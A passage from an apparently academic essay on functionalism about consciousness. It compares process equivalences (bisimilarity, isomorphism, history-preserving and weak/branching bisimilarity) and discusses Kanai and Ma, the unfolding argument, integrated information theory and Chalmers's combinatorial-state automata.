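Their definition starts from a system P with a set of states, a set of admissible interventions, a set of possible future inputs and a family of readouts. Each readout J gives the joint values of some parts of the system through a function η_J. Let Φ_t(x, a, ω) be the state that P reaches at time t if it starts in x, undergoes intervention a and receives the inputs ω. The role of x is the function ρ_x that gives, for every a, ω and J, the sequence of readings

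ρ_x(a, ω, J) = η_J(Φ_t(x, a, ω)) for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Two states are equivalent if they have the same role. The mechanism-enriched canonical structure MCan(P) consists of the reachable states of P, with equivalent states merged. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the system's output, MCan(P) is the old structure Can(P).

Kanai and Ma illustrate the change with a machine that has two one-bit registers, x and y, and displays x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the input and the old x differ, and 0 otherwise. If both registers start at 0 and the machine reads a 1 followed by 0s, it displays 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating, like a blinking indicator light.

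One can unfold this machine into a circuit without loops. The circuit has a separate pair of nodes for each step up to T (x₀ and y₀, x₁ and y₁, and so on), and each node receives its value only once. For up to T inputs, the circuit produces the same display as the machine. But if an experimenter holds register y at 0 in the original machine, the light stops blinking and no later input can restart it. To do the same in the circuit, the experimenter would have to hold every later y node at 0 separately, because no single part plays the role of y throughout. Kanai and Ma conclude that the interventions on the two systems do not match one to one, so their enriched structures differ. A table that lists the display for each input history also differs in structure from the machine, unless it contains a part that behaves like y.

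They treat the circuit and the machine as sharing the old canonical structure, which is not quite right. Canonical functionalism compares futures of every length, but the circuit stops after T steps. A strict comparison needs a circuit that runs forever.

A system C realises the organization of a conscious system B if there are one-to-one pairings of their states, inputs, interventions and readouts that preserve every transition and response. C may store as 0 what B stores as 1, because the pairings cover readouts too. The states must be distinctions that make a causal difference within each system, not groupings imposed by an observer. Let K(P) be the structure of P at a chosen level of detail, and suppose that some property Q of conscious systems is invariant under isomorphism of this structure. If C realises the organization of B, then K(C) and K(B) are isomorphic, so Q(C) = Q(B).

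Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the result, an invariance principle applied to a particular interface, follows almost immediately from their definitions. They use it against the argument that a simulated brain can no more be conscious than simulated water can be wet. Anyone who accepts the principle but denies that a simulation is conscious has to name some relevant structure that the simulation lacks.

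They also offer a version for imperfect copies, which an equivalence cannot express. Suppose the difference between two systems' experiences is never more than L times the difference between their structures, for some fixed number L. Then systems whose structures differ by less than ε have experiences that differ by less than Lε. On this assumption, losing one neuron would make little difference to experience if it made little difference to the structure. But nobody yet knows how to measure either difference. The assumption is also false if experience can switch off abruptly while a brain changes gradually.

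### Who decides which interventions are admissible?

If only ordinary inputs and outputs are admissible, the revised principle is the same as the behaviourism of the earlier proposal. If every physically possible intervention is admissible, even nudging a single molecule, hardly anything except a physical duplicate will match a brain. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism could accept that version. Kanai and Ma say that if biological features matter to consciousness, they belong in the structure that a copy has to preserve.

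Kanai and Ma want the system itself to settle what is admissible. They set five conditions for a grouping of physical states to be intrinsic:

- Physical processes carry the transitions between groups.
- Interventions change the groups in lawful ways.
- The resulting structure survives a renaming of the variables.
- The groups differ in their causal roles.
- Each group, together with the input and the intervention, determines the next group.

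The conditions exclude arbitrary codes, such as Putnam's pairing of an object's successive states with those of an automaton. But a brain might have intrinsic groupings at the level of ion channels, neurons or whole regions. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a system can have several and leave the choice between them open. They add that whether an intrinsic grouping matters to consciousness is a further question.

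Kanai and Ma's verdict on the unfolded circuit depends on this choice. We could group the circuit's states by the current values of x and y, meaning the values of the nodes just computed. Each group and the next input then determine the next group, as in the original machine. Holding the current y at 0 from now on would count as one intervention, although it affects many nodes. Kanai and Ma say that the circuit has no such variable of its own. Yet in replying to integrated information theory, they argue that a unit could be a mixture of several physical elements. If such mixtures can be units in a computer, they need to explain why a combination of nodes cannot be a unit in the circuit.

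A bigger lookup table causes the same difficulty. It has an entry for every history of inputs *and interventions*, listing all the readings that would follow. If interventions can come at any step, we can treat them as extra inputs and the readings as extra outputs. The earlier proof that deterministic systems with the same complete behaviour have isomorphic canonical structures then applies. So the table has the same enriched structure as the system it copies, unless we refuse to count its entry for "hold y at 0" as an intervention on a part. Kanai and Ma accept that a table would pass if its physical organization supported the same responses, but say that it would then be more than a mere table. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an account of what a part is, which the labels do not provide.

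The list of admissible interventions therefore depends on a theory of consciousness. This is acceptable as long as the theorist says so. Someone who thinks feedback is essential will insist on a lasting register, while a behaviourist will not. The preservation result holds for both lists, so it supports neither.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) consider systems that match at the outer interface but differ at an inner one. They use these systems to argue against any theory that identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts interact. Recurrent processing theory, for example, holds that seeing becomes conscious when later stages of visual processing feed back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory holds that a feedforward system, which has no loops, is never conscious.

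Both feedforward and recurrent networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. From this, Doerig and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. Any recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
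4. Brain activity cannot serve as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

These theories are therefore false if they allow that a feedforward counterpart can be conscious, and no experiment can support them if they deny it. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same patterns of spikes as the part it replaces. The patient would still say that the rain was music to their ears, and every experiment on hearing would give the same results as before.

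Premises 3 and 4 fix the interface, with premise 3 leaving out internal measurements and premise 4 giving the reason. The argument therefore concerns evidence. It shows that evidence from the outer interface cannot support a theory that distinguishes between systems that match at that interface, but it does not show that the patient with the implant hears anything.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. If we found feedback in every human who reported hearing something, and never in those who reported hearing nothing, ordinary induction would give us some reason to doubt the patient's report. The reason would be weak, because everyone with feedback would also have had the normal input-output function, so we could not tell from the human data which of the two mattered.

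Doerig and colleagues also point out that experiments with electrodes or magnetic stimulation still measure input-output functions, with part of the input arriving by a different route. So for any list of electrodes drawn up in advance, a feedforward network could in principle respond to all of them as the brain does. But once the network is built, an experimenter can put an electrode somewhere else. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded systems tend to diverge from their recurrent counterparts when somebody intervenes on them, and suggests that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. Doerig and colleagues do not need whole brains, however, since feedforward and recurrent networks have both played Atari games at a superhuman level.

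Doerig and colleagues think that functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They describe a feedforward version in which each layer copies the information to the next, so that other processes can access it at any time. But broadcasting is an internal event too, and a lookup table could give the same answers without it. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) asks what behaviour would show that a lookup table implements a global workspace. If no behaviour would, the theory needs an inner interface, and the unfolding argument applies to it too.

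### The reply from integrated information theory

Proponents of integrated information theory accept that unfolded systems exist, but they hold that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure and not on what it does. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems, each with three binary units, that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The theory assigns them different experiences because their units interact differently. Even an interface that shows the state of the whole system at every step would reveal too little to apply the theory, because the experience it assigns depends on what each group of units does to the others.

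*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as ordinary computers do. The computer is made of simple on-off units and simulates another system of such units with full functional equivalence. According to the theory, the two are not equivalent in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. The paper concludes that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experience. This conclusion depends on the theory, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

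Kanai and Ma object that taking a computer's hardware elements as its units is itself an outsider's choice. They also question integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, which says that a system is conscious only at the scale where its integrated information is greatest. Without this postulate, a simulation might have experiences at the scale of the program, whether or not the hardware had any. The postulate at least specifies which scale counts, which Kanai and Ma's own theory does not do. But the postulate is a claim about consciousness that a functionalist can reject.

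Another objection to the unfolding argument, from Albantakis, is that it ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, but an unconscious replacement could not. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that if integrated information theory were true, experience would have no effects. We could then no longer trust reports of experience, including those on which the theory's own axioms rest. This goes too far, because an implant that produced a report without experience would show only that a report is not conclusive evidence of experience in an unfamiliar system. It would not show that experience plays no part in producing our reports, just as a smoke alarm that goes off when someone presses the test button does not show that smoke never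 sets it off.

*When philosophical nuance matters* gives a more helpful diagnosis: both integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory allow consciousness in non-biological systems that have the right abstract network structure, so both may be compatible with functionalism. Supporters of the unfolding argument describe function at a lower resolution than these theories do, which means the two sides use different interfaces.

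In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2021) bases two kinds of functionalism on the upper two levels of Hanson and Walker's scale. Level-1 functionalism depends only on the abstract table of states, while Level-2 functionalism also depends on how components encode the states. In the tollbooth circuits, for example, the code 100 in the circuit with feedback and the code 111 in the other circuit represent the same Level-1 state.

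Ganesh was replying to Kleiner and Hoel, who had generalised the unfolding argument to cover any substitution that keeps a system's reports the same but changes what a theory predicts about its experience. Ganesh proves that no such substitution exists for a Level-1 theory. Ganesh argues that a change that preserves all the inputs and outputs also preserves the functional structure, and a Level-1 theory's predictions depend only on that structure.

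For deterministic machines, Park's theorem justifies inferring the same structure from the same outputs. The complete behaviour of such a machine therefore determines everything about the states that Level-1 theories posit. This makes the theories safe, and it is also what made canonical functionalism a form of behaviourism. But their safety is little reason to accept them. A theory on which every system is in pain would also be safe, since no substitution could change its prediction.

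### Users' purposes and facts about experience

Van Glabbeek recommends being pragmatic about equivalences, and the same approach suits interfaces, since a comparison can leave out internal activity that doesn't interest the user. For example, a customer and a repairer need different interfaces for the same drinks machine.

For a realist about experience, though, whether the patient with the implant hears the rain does not depend on anyone's purpose. Integrated information theory relies on a distinction between a user's perspective and the system's own. The article *Consciousness* says that a feedforward network can do many useful things from a user's perspective but does not exist "for itself". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* similarly holds that causes and effects outside a system's own cause–effect structure do not exist from the system's perspective.

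The realist can still accept most of what van Glabbeek says. Once we have stated an equivalence and an interface, nobody's purposes affect whether two systems are equivalent. If the labels leave out the register, M and N are bisimilar for everyone. The realist also believes that whether two systems have the same experience does not depend on our purposes. The realist does not need a single "true" process equivalence either, because many invariance principles can be true together.

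Van Glabbeek's work on design provides a test that a realist can use. Engineers often replace one action with several smaller ones as they fill in the details of a design, and some equivalences are not preserved by this change. In one design, two processors can perform a and b independently, but a processor that finishes a early may also take on b. A second design decides beforehand whether to do a and b independently or one after the other. The two designs are equivalent under many of the equivalences in the literature. If we split a into a₁ and a₂ and put each system in an environment where a₂ has to wait for b, the first design never gets stuck, but the second does if it has decided to do b after a, because b is then waiting for a₂ while a₂ is waiting for b.

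A neuron's firing can be described as one action or as a great many movements of ions. If nothing in nature makes one of these descriptions the right one, whether two systems have the same experience should not depend on which we use. So a realist has a reason to prefer equivalences that still hold when actions are split into smaller ones. But testing an equivalence this way splits a shared action identically in both systems, so it cannot reveal a register that the labels leave out. To include the register, we have to decide which parts of a system count.

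## Isomorphism, bisimilarity and the causal structure of parts

Isomorphism is the finest relation on the scale, but two systems can have exactly the same states and transitions and still consist of quite different parts. Isomorphism separates some machines that bisimilarity groups together, such as the two parity machines, but it adds only a count of states. Someone who thinks that a system's parts matter to experience therefore can't rely on isomorphism to distinguish systems by their parts.

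### One-to-one bisimulations

We can write an isomorphism as a function f that pairs the states of two systems one to one. It preserves the start state, and for all states s and s′ and every action a,

s —a→ s′ if and only if f(s) —a→ f(s′).

If f is an isomorphism between two systems, the pairs (s, f(s)) form a bisimulation. Conversely, suppose a bisimulation pairs the states of two systems one to one, start state with start state. If s can do a and become s′, then the partner of s must be able to do a and become a partner of s′. Since s′ has only one partner, the pairing preserves every arrow. An isomorphism is therefore a one-to-one bisimulation.

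The two blinking creatures are the simplest pair that is bisimilar but not isomorphic, because no one-to-one pairing can match the single state p with both q and r. A cycle of any length, even a million states, with "blink" on every arrow is also bisimilar to the one-state loop, and so is an endless line of states that never repeats.

Putnam's argument about rocks works best for automata without inputs or outputs, and Chalmers points out that these have hardly any structure. Their states form a sequence that ends in a cycle, or at most a few such sequences. He shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial implements all such automata. If we label every step "tick", they are also all bisimilar to the one-state loop. A functionalist who relies on bisimilarity can therefore grant that a rock has the organization of every such automaton, because that organization is only that of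 a one-state loop.

### Scheutz's case for bisimulation

Philosophers have already debated isomorphism and bisimulation in connection with implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) describes a "Standard Position" on which a system implements a computation if some mapping between them preserves the structure of the transitions. This position is clear and makes implementation an objective matter, independent of anyone's interests, but it counts far too many systems as implementing computations. John Searle argued that a brick wall, which typically has more than 10²⁵ atoms, contains so much microscopic activity that some pattern in it must have the structure of a word processor.

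Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argued that no account based on a correspondence between single states can overcome Putnam's result. He proposed replacing talk of computation and implementation with the "realization of a function", a notion he developed from physical theories. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, returned to implementation and argued that accounts based on isomorphism are untenable and that implementation has to rest on bisimulation. His reasons were that bisimulation can block unwanted implementations and that it fits the way people in computing think.

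Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, illustrate the second reason. A compiler often "unrolls" a loop by writing out the repeated step twice before jumping back to the beginning, which turns a one-state loop into a two-state cycle. Nobody concludes that the computer has stopped running the program, but they would have to if running a program required an isomorphism. Bisimulation also excludes at least those unwanted implementations that rely on pairings based on a single run, because every move needs a match, including moves that the system never makes.

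Scheutz accepts the drawback that we can no longer tell from implementation whether two bisimilar systems are also isomorphic, so computational complexity and causal complexity can differ. The prime-tester shows how large the difference can be, since it is bisimilar to a single-state device that always outputs zero. If any bisimulation is enough for implementation, the simple device implements the prime-tester, and we can infer nothing about a device's complexity from the complexity of the computation it implements.

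According to Scheutz, this does not seem to affect computationalism, the view that cognition is computation, but its consequences for functionalism are unclear. For deterministic machines, at least, Park's theorem implies that a functionalist who equates functional organization with implementation in Scheutz's sense is a behaviourist. A functionalist who cares about causal complexity has to find it in something other than this kind of implementation.

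### Implementation as a function

Chalmers calls the relation between a computation and the system that implements it an isomorphism, which makes him an obvious target for Scheutz, but Chalmers's definition is more permissive than the word suggests. It sorts physical states into types and then pairs the types one to one with the automaton's states, so many physical states may correspond to a single formal one. Equivalently, a mapping f takes each physical state, input and output to a formal one. For every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of the automaton, if the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

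Suppose the automaton M is deterministic and has a rule for every combination of state and input, and relabel the physical inputs and outputs with their formal counterparts. Then f is a bisimulation between the physical system P and M:

1. If M can move from f(s) under some rule, Chalmers's condition ensures that P, given a corresponding input in s, makes a move with the same label to a state that f takes to the right place.
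2. If P moves from s on input i, M has exactly one rule for f(s) and f(i). By the same condition, P's move agrees with that rule, so M can match it.

So for these automata, implementation is a bisimulation that is also a function, meaning that each physical state has just one partner. An isomorphism is the special case in which no two physical states share a partner.

It follows that two systems that implement a common automaton M are bisimilar. Suppose the two mappings, f and g, take the start states to the same state of M. We relate a state x of the first system to a state y of the second whenever f(x) = g(y). Any move from x has a match in M, which in turn has a match from y, and the same holds in reverse. Conversely, if two deterministic systems are bisimilar and have finitely many roles between them, both implement the automaton we get by merging states with the same role. (Chalmers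 allows the mapping to skip unreachable states.) For such systems, implementing a common automaton with these inputs and outputs is equivalent to being bisimilar.

This suggests an answer that Chalmers could give to Scheutz. Chalmers's definition allows extra physical states, so the compiler may unroll any number of loops. But unlike a plain bisimulation, the definition has a direction. The creature with two states implements the one-state loop, but the loop does not implement the two-state cycle, because a function cannot map one state to two. An implementing system therefore needs at least as many states as the automaton, and its causal complexity, if we measure it by counting states, can't fall below the computational complexity. This helps a functionalist less than it seems to, however, because the prime-tester and the one-state device still implement a common automaton. If sameness of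 organization requires only that, the two have the same organization.

The second step of the proof needs determinism. A device that always turns into a tea machine would never do anything that the rules of the drinks machine Q forbid, but it could do only half of what Q can do. Q could simulate the device, but not the reverse. Chalmers says that simple changes extend his account to nondeterministic automata. For implementation to remain a bisimulation, one of those changes must require the system to be capable of every move the automaton can make.

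Which automata a system implements also depends heavily on how we map its inputs and outputs. If we may map all of a system's inputs to one input and all its outputs to one output, every system implements the automaton with a single state. Chalmers accepts this as harmless, and it is, as long as nobody takes sharing that automaton to be enough for sharing experiences. At an interface with only one label, any two systems that never stop are bisimilar.

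### Humming and tapping

Of the two creatures discussed earlier, one can hum and tap at the same time, and the other can do them in either order but never together. If a is the hum and b is the tap, the first creature in process notation is a‖b, two independent activities side by side, and the second is ab+ba.

| State of either creature | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| has done neither | go to "has hummed" | go to "has tapped" |
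| has hummed | – | go to "has done both" |
| has tapped | go to "has done both" | – |
| has done both | – | – |

The table describes both creatures, assuming that the second ends up in the same state whichever order it chooses. Their labelled transition systems are isomorphic, which is a stronger relation than bisimilarity, so no relation on the scale can separate them, even though only the first creature has two parts that work independently.

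This is because a transition system treats simultaneous actions as a choice between orders. *A Logic for True Concurrency* (2011) contrasts this "interleaving" approach with approaches that treat concurrency as primitive, and calls the split a major dichotomy in the field. Interleaving works as long as actions are indivisible. If the hum consists of a beginning a₁ and an end a₂, the first creature can tap in the middle of it, which gives the trace a₁ba₂. The second creature can perform only a₁a₂b and ba₁a₂. So once we describe the hum in more detail, the two creatures' transition systems, which were isomorphic, are no longer even trace equivalent.

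Van Glabbeek calls this splitting action refinement, and the humming creatures show that it preserves neither trace equivalence nor bisimilarity when systems can contain parallel parts. Splitting the arrows of the table would not distinguish the creatures, because replacing each a arrow with an a₁ arrow followed by an a₂ arrow gives the second creature's behaviour, whichever creature we started with. We have to know which actions are independent before drawing the graph.

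A realist about experience already had a reason to want an equivalence that is preserved when actions are split, and brains make that reason more pressing because their events all take time and many overlap. If a theory treats each firing as an indivisible step and then interleaves the steps, it treats a brain the same as a machine that can update its neurons one at a time in any order the brain allows. Perhaps the two have the same experience, but the theory would have settled that question by a notational convention.

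By Vaandrager's theorem, labelling the beginning and end of each action is enough to recover the event structure of a deterministic system, but it does not repair interleaving in general. *Bisimulations Respecting Duration and Causality for the Non-interleaving Applied π-Calculus* (2022) recounts that people commonly argued for such a reduction in the early 1990s, until van Glabbeek and Vaandrager showed that no amount of splitting preserves everything one wants from a theory of independent actions. This fails, for example, when two actions with the same name overlap. Suppose a creature has begun two hums and cannot tap until a particular one of them ends. When a hum ends, the label does not show which one it was.

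### Histories of causes

Another approach records the causes of each action. In an event structure of the kind Vaandrager uses, a configuration is a set of events that can have happened so far, and it must include every event its members depend on. History-preserving bisimilarity compares two event structures by matching their configurations event by event. According to *Reduction of Event Structures under History Preserving Bisimulation* (2014), it adds to ordinary bisimilarity the requirement that matched events have the same "causal history".

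A history-preserving bisimulation is a set of triples (C, f, D), where C and D are configurations of the two systems and f pairs their events one to one, so that one event in C depends on another exactly when its partner in D depends on the other's partner. The set contains the triple in which no events have happened yet. For every triple in the set, if C can grow by one event, D must be able to grow by an event with the same label, and the triple that results from adding this pair of events to f must also be in the set. The same holds with C and D exchanged.

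The two creatures fail this test in two rounds. The attacker has the first creature hum, and the defender has the second one hum. Then the attacker has the first creature tap. The second creature can tap too, but in ab the tap depends on the hum, whereas in a‖b it depends on nothing, so the defender cannot extend the pairing and loses.

A stricter version also allows moves backwards. As *Conflict vs Causality in Event Structures* (2019) defines it, a history-preserving bisimulation is hereditary if we can undo an event that nothing else in the configuration depends on, remove its partner as well, and still have a triple in the set. Suppose that a third creature's first action commits it to one of three patterns, where c is a whistle:

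- a‖(b+c): it hums, and independently either taps or whistles.
- (a+c)‖b: it taps, and independently either hums or whistles.
- a‖b: it hums and taps independently.

A fourth creature has only the first two patterns. As long as no action is undone, it can always imitate the third pattern. If the third creature hums first, the fourth hums in its second pattern, where humming rules out whistling and leaves only the tap. If the third creature taps first, the fourth taps in its first pattern. But if both hum and then tap in this way, and we then undo the hum, the third creature can only hum, while the fourth can hum or whistle. The two are history-preserving bisimilar, but not hereditarily so.

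*Hereditary History-Preserving Bisimilarity* (2025) describes these two relations as the coarsest and the finest that survive action refinement and respect causality, branching and their interplay, while ignoring choices between identical alternatives. They therefore mark the limits of the range open to a functionalist who wants all of these properties. Step and pomset bisimilarity are coarser. Step bisimilarity requires systems to match sets of independent actions performed at once, which is enough to distinguish a‖b from ab+ba. Pomset bisimilarity requires them to match whole patterns of causally ordered actions. *A Logic for True Concurrency* characterises all these relations with one logic, whose formulas can mention particular events and what they depend on. The full logic corresponds to the hereditary version, and ordinary Hennessy–Milner logic is the fragment that corresponds to bisimilarity.

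These relations are neither finer nor coarser than graph isomorphism, so they do not simply extend the scale beyond it. They separate a‖b from ab+ba, which can have isomorphic graphs, but they identify a+a with a, even if the two alternatives lead to separate end states and the graphs are not isomorphic. They also do not capture all of a system's parts, because an event structure for the visible actions leaves out any register that never affects those actions.

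### Automata with components

Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) are defined in terms of parts. A CSA's state is a list of values [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], one for each component, and each component has finitely many possible values. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the whole current list and the input. The outputs have rules of the same kind.

Here are two devices with no inputs. Each has two cells, x and y, that hold 0 or 1, and a lamp that flashes when both cells hold 0.

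| | The ring | The counter |
|---|---|---|
| New value of x | the old y | 1 if the old x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| New value of y | the opposite of the old x | the opposite of the old y |
| Successive values of xy | 00, 01, 11, 10, then 00 again | 00, 01, 10, 11, then 00 again |

Both devices go through a cycle of four states and flash once per cycle, so their transition systems are isomorphic, but their parts interact differently. In the ring, each cell depends only on the other, while in the counter, y depends only on itself and x depends on both. If someone jams x at 0, the ring's y settles at 1, while the counter's y keeps alternating. Renaming the cells or their values cannot turn one pattern of dependence into the other. Hanson and Walker's two tollbooth circuits are an eight-state example of the same difference. Kanai and Ma's earlier proposal compares systems only at their outer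 boundary, so under it the ring and the counter have the same structure.

To implement a CSA, a physical system must divide into distinct regions, one for each component, and the state of a region must fix the value of its own component. In symbols, the mapping has the form

f(s¹, …, sⁿ) = (f₁(s¹), …, fₙ(sⁿ)).

This is still a functional bisimulation for the whole automaton, but we can assemble it from a separate mapping for each region.

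The regions are essential. In the counter, let z be 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they agree. As the counter runs, x always takes the old value of z, and z always becomes the opposite of the old x. These are the ring's rules, so the counter would also implement the ring if any grouping of total states could serve as a component. The only thing preventing this is that z has no region to itself.

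Chalmers shows that the same trick works for every CSA. Suppose a system implements the ordinary automaton we get by treating each list as a single unstructured state. We can then identify the first component's having the value 1 with the collection of all physical states that correspond to lists with 1 in first place, and treat the other values and components likewise. These collections obey all the CSA's rules. Without some condition of independence, then, a CSA's division into parts makes it no harder to implement than a finite-state automaton.

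It is less clear that the condition should be about regions. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space and tracks it with a pointer, so the same region may hold different components at different times. Chalmers suggests that either a more flexible condition or a two-stage definition might cover such cases. The two-stage definition would first find a more complex CSA with fixed regions, then derive the simpler one from it mathematically. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* instead proposes criteria of independence based on information. The choice of condition matters for experience because Kanai and Ma's unfolded circuit also has variables spread over many nodes, which a strict condition excludes but a loose enough one might allow.

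### Can a lookup table have the right parts?

A system must satisfy many constraints to implement a CSA with regions. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components that have ten values each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and each must lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy all these constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), and sees no reason to think that Searle's wall would do so.

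However, someone could design a false implementation rather than rely on chance. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs can implement any finite-state automaton with the right dispositions, so Chalmers asks whether records could also fake a CSA. If three components in the states a, b and c each add the input I to their own record, the result is [aI, bI, cI]. This fails because the CSA's first component normally has to respond to the other two, and here its record contains nothing about them.

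The repair is to copy everything into every component, so that the next state is [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each component then has a full history and can stand for whatever value the CSA requires. But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. With as many components as a brain has, the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

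Like Block's table, this one is too large to exist but is still a counterexample in principle, and Chalmers does not dismiss it. He thinks that it lacks the right causal structure and that his definition therefore needs another clause, perhaps one that requires a uniform mechanism behind each transition. A defender of organizational invariance could reply, as the behaviourist did about Block's table, that a law of nature need not cover impossible systems. The same rejoinder applies here, that a deeper principle would include whatever such systems lack. Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account fails to block the triviality arguments.

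### A second axis

Only the strictest way of comparing CSAs belongs in the table of equivalences as a new last row, below isomorphism. If two systems match one to one in every component, their transition systems are isomorphic, and the ring and the counter show that the converse fails. But implementation allows many physical states to stand for one value of a component. Suppose we build a second ring whose cell x also records whether the number of completed cycles is even or odd, and this record affects nothing else. The second ring has eight reachable states.

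| Compared with the ring | Bisimilar | Isomorphic | Implements the ring's CSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter | yes | yes | no |
| The ring with a record | yes | no | yes |

Neither of the last two columns entails the other, because how strictly we match states is a separate choice from whether we match them whole or part by part. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance requires a part-by-part match, but the matching of states can be quite loose. He does count the possible states of each component, but these are the states in the description, and a neuron or chip can have many more.

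For a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism, describing a system as a CSA is more useful than requiring isomorphism. Isomorphism gives a calculation no more weight than an idle record, whereas a CSA can describe the prime-tester as a set of registers that depend on each other in the way the calculation requires, which a device with one state lacks. This does not prove that the difference matters to experience, but it looks like the kind of difference functionalists had in mind.

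The contrast is sharpest for someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. If we count only the world outside as input and bodily movement as output, this person has neither. If we label every step "tick", a deterministic description of the person is bisimilar to a clock. Isomorphism adds only the number of steps before the states repeat, if they ever do. Chalmers suggests either moving the boundary inwards, so that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex counts as input, or using a CSA without inputs or outputs, which still has a rule for what each neuron would do if others were in different states. The second option is better because it does not require a new boundary for every injury.

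CSAs make an invariance principle harder to formulate. A system can implement several CSAs, under different divisions into parts, so sharing some CSA is not a transitive relation. Suppose y shares one CSA, M, with x, and another, N, with z. Then x and z need not have any interesting structure in common. But if sharing either CSA guaranteed the same experience for the whole system, all three systems would have to have the same experience.

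Chalmers has a way to avoid this. A powerful computer might run two programs at once, each sufficient for a mind, and he would expect two minds to result. He therefore suggests ascribing mental properties to a pair, consisting of a system and a CSA that it implements. He treats Searle's Chinese room in the same way. A person there carries out a program for conversing in Chinese by manipulating marks on paper. The person's brain implements one CSA and the marks implement another, so the person's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about the second. On this proposal, the experience E(x) becomes E(x, M), and the invariance principle states that if x and y both implement M and are in corresponding states, then

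E(x, M) = E(y, M).

In the example, x and y must then agree with respect to M, and y and z with respect to N, but nothing follows about x and z.

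## Weak and branching bisimilarity for systems with silent steps

When we deleted the register's value from the labels of the parity machines, each arrow still had an input and a display. But many arrows in a detailed description of a brain or a computer represent only internal events. If the interface leaves these events out, their labels are empty, and computer scientists write the Greek letter τ (tau) instead. A move labelled τ is a silent step, which takes the system from one state to another but can't be seen at the chosen interface.

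In Milner's CCS, a silent step τ results when two parts of a system communicate. In the related Algebra of Communicating Processes, an operator hides chosen actions by renaming them to τ.

Strong bisimilarity, the version used so far, treats τ like any other label, so systems must match each other's silent steps one for one. It distinguishes a program that adds two numbers in three internal steps from one that takes four. This is too strict for most purposes. According to *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum*, a chapter of Bisping's thesis, almost all applications of concurrency theory use equivalences that can ignore differences in internal activity.

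### Two ways to ignore silent steps

Write t ⇒ t′ if t can reach t′ by any number of silent steps, including none. Let R be a symmetric relation between states, so that t R s whenever s R t. R is a weak bisimulation if, whenever s R t and s can do α (visible or silent) and become s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

- α is τ and s′ R t, so t can match the move by staying where it is.
- t ⇒ t₁ —α→ t₂ ⇒ t′ for some states t₁, t₂ and t′, and s′ R t′.

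Two systems are weakly bisimilar if some weak bisimulation relates their start states. Milner called this observation equivalence. *Branching time and abstraction in bisimulation semantics* (van Glabbeek and Weijland, 1996) proposes a finer relation, branching bisimilarity, which adds the requirements s R t₁ and s′ R t₂ to the second condition. The matching system must still be equivalent to s just before it does α, and already equivalent to s′ just afterwards.

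The simplest example is τa, which takes a silent step and then does a. It is weakly bisimilar to the process a, which can stay in place when τa takes its silent step. When the process a does its action, τa can match it by taking the silent step and then doing a. The two processes are also branching bisimilar, because the silent step takes τa to the process a itself, which satisfies the extra requirements of branching bisimilarity.

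The processes a+τb and a+b are not even weakly bisimilar. Let a be a hum and b a tap. The creature a+b can do either. The creature a+τb can hum at first, but it may take a silent step that leaves it able only to tap. The creature a+b has no silent steps, so it can match this one only by staying where it is, and there it can still hum. Neither relation ignores this silent step, because it changes what the creature can do. Replacing b with the equivalent τb inside a choice can therefore produce a system that is not equivalent to the original, which matters for any argument about replacing parts.

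The third pair separates weak from branching bisimilarity. Let a, b and c again be the coin, tea and coffee.

- V is a(b+τc). After the coin, it offers tea, but it may silently switch to offering coffee instead.
- W is a(b+τc)+ac. It can do everything V can, but the coin may also take it straight to the state that offers only coffee.

V might fail to match only one move, in which W takes the coin and goes directly to a state where it can serve only coffee. Under weak bisimilarity, V can match this move by taking the coin and then silently switching to coffee. Branching bisimilarity also requires V's state just after taking the coin to be equivalent to W's coffee-only state, and it isn't, because V can still serve tea at that point.

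The equivalence of V and W is an instance of Milner's third τ-law, one of three laws he used to axiomatise the version of weak bisimilarity that is preserved inside choices. Van Glabbeek and Weijland also consider two intermediate relations, each with only one of the two extra requirements. Delay bisimilarity requires s′ R t₂, and η-bisimilarity requires s R t₁. The table shows which laws each relation obeys.

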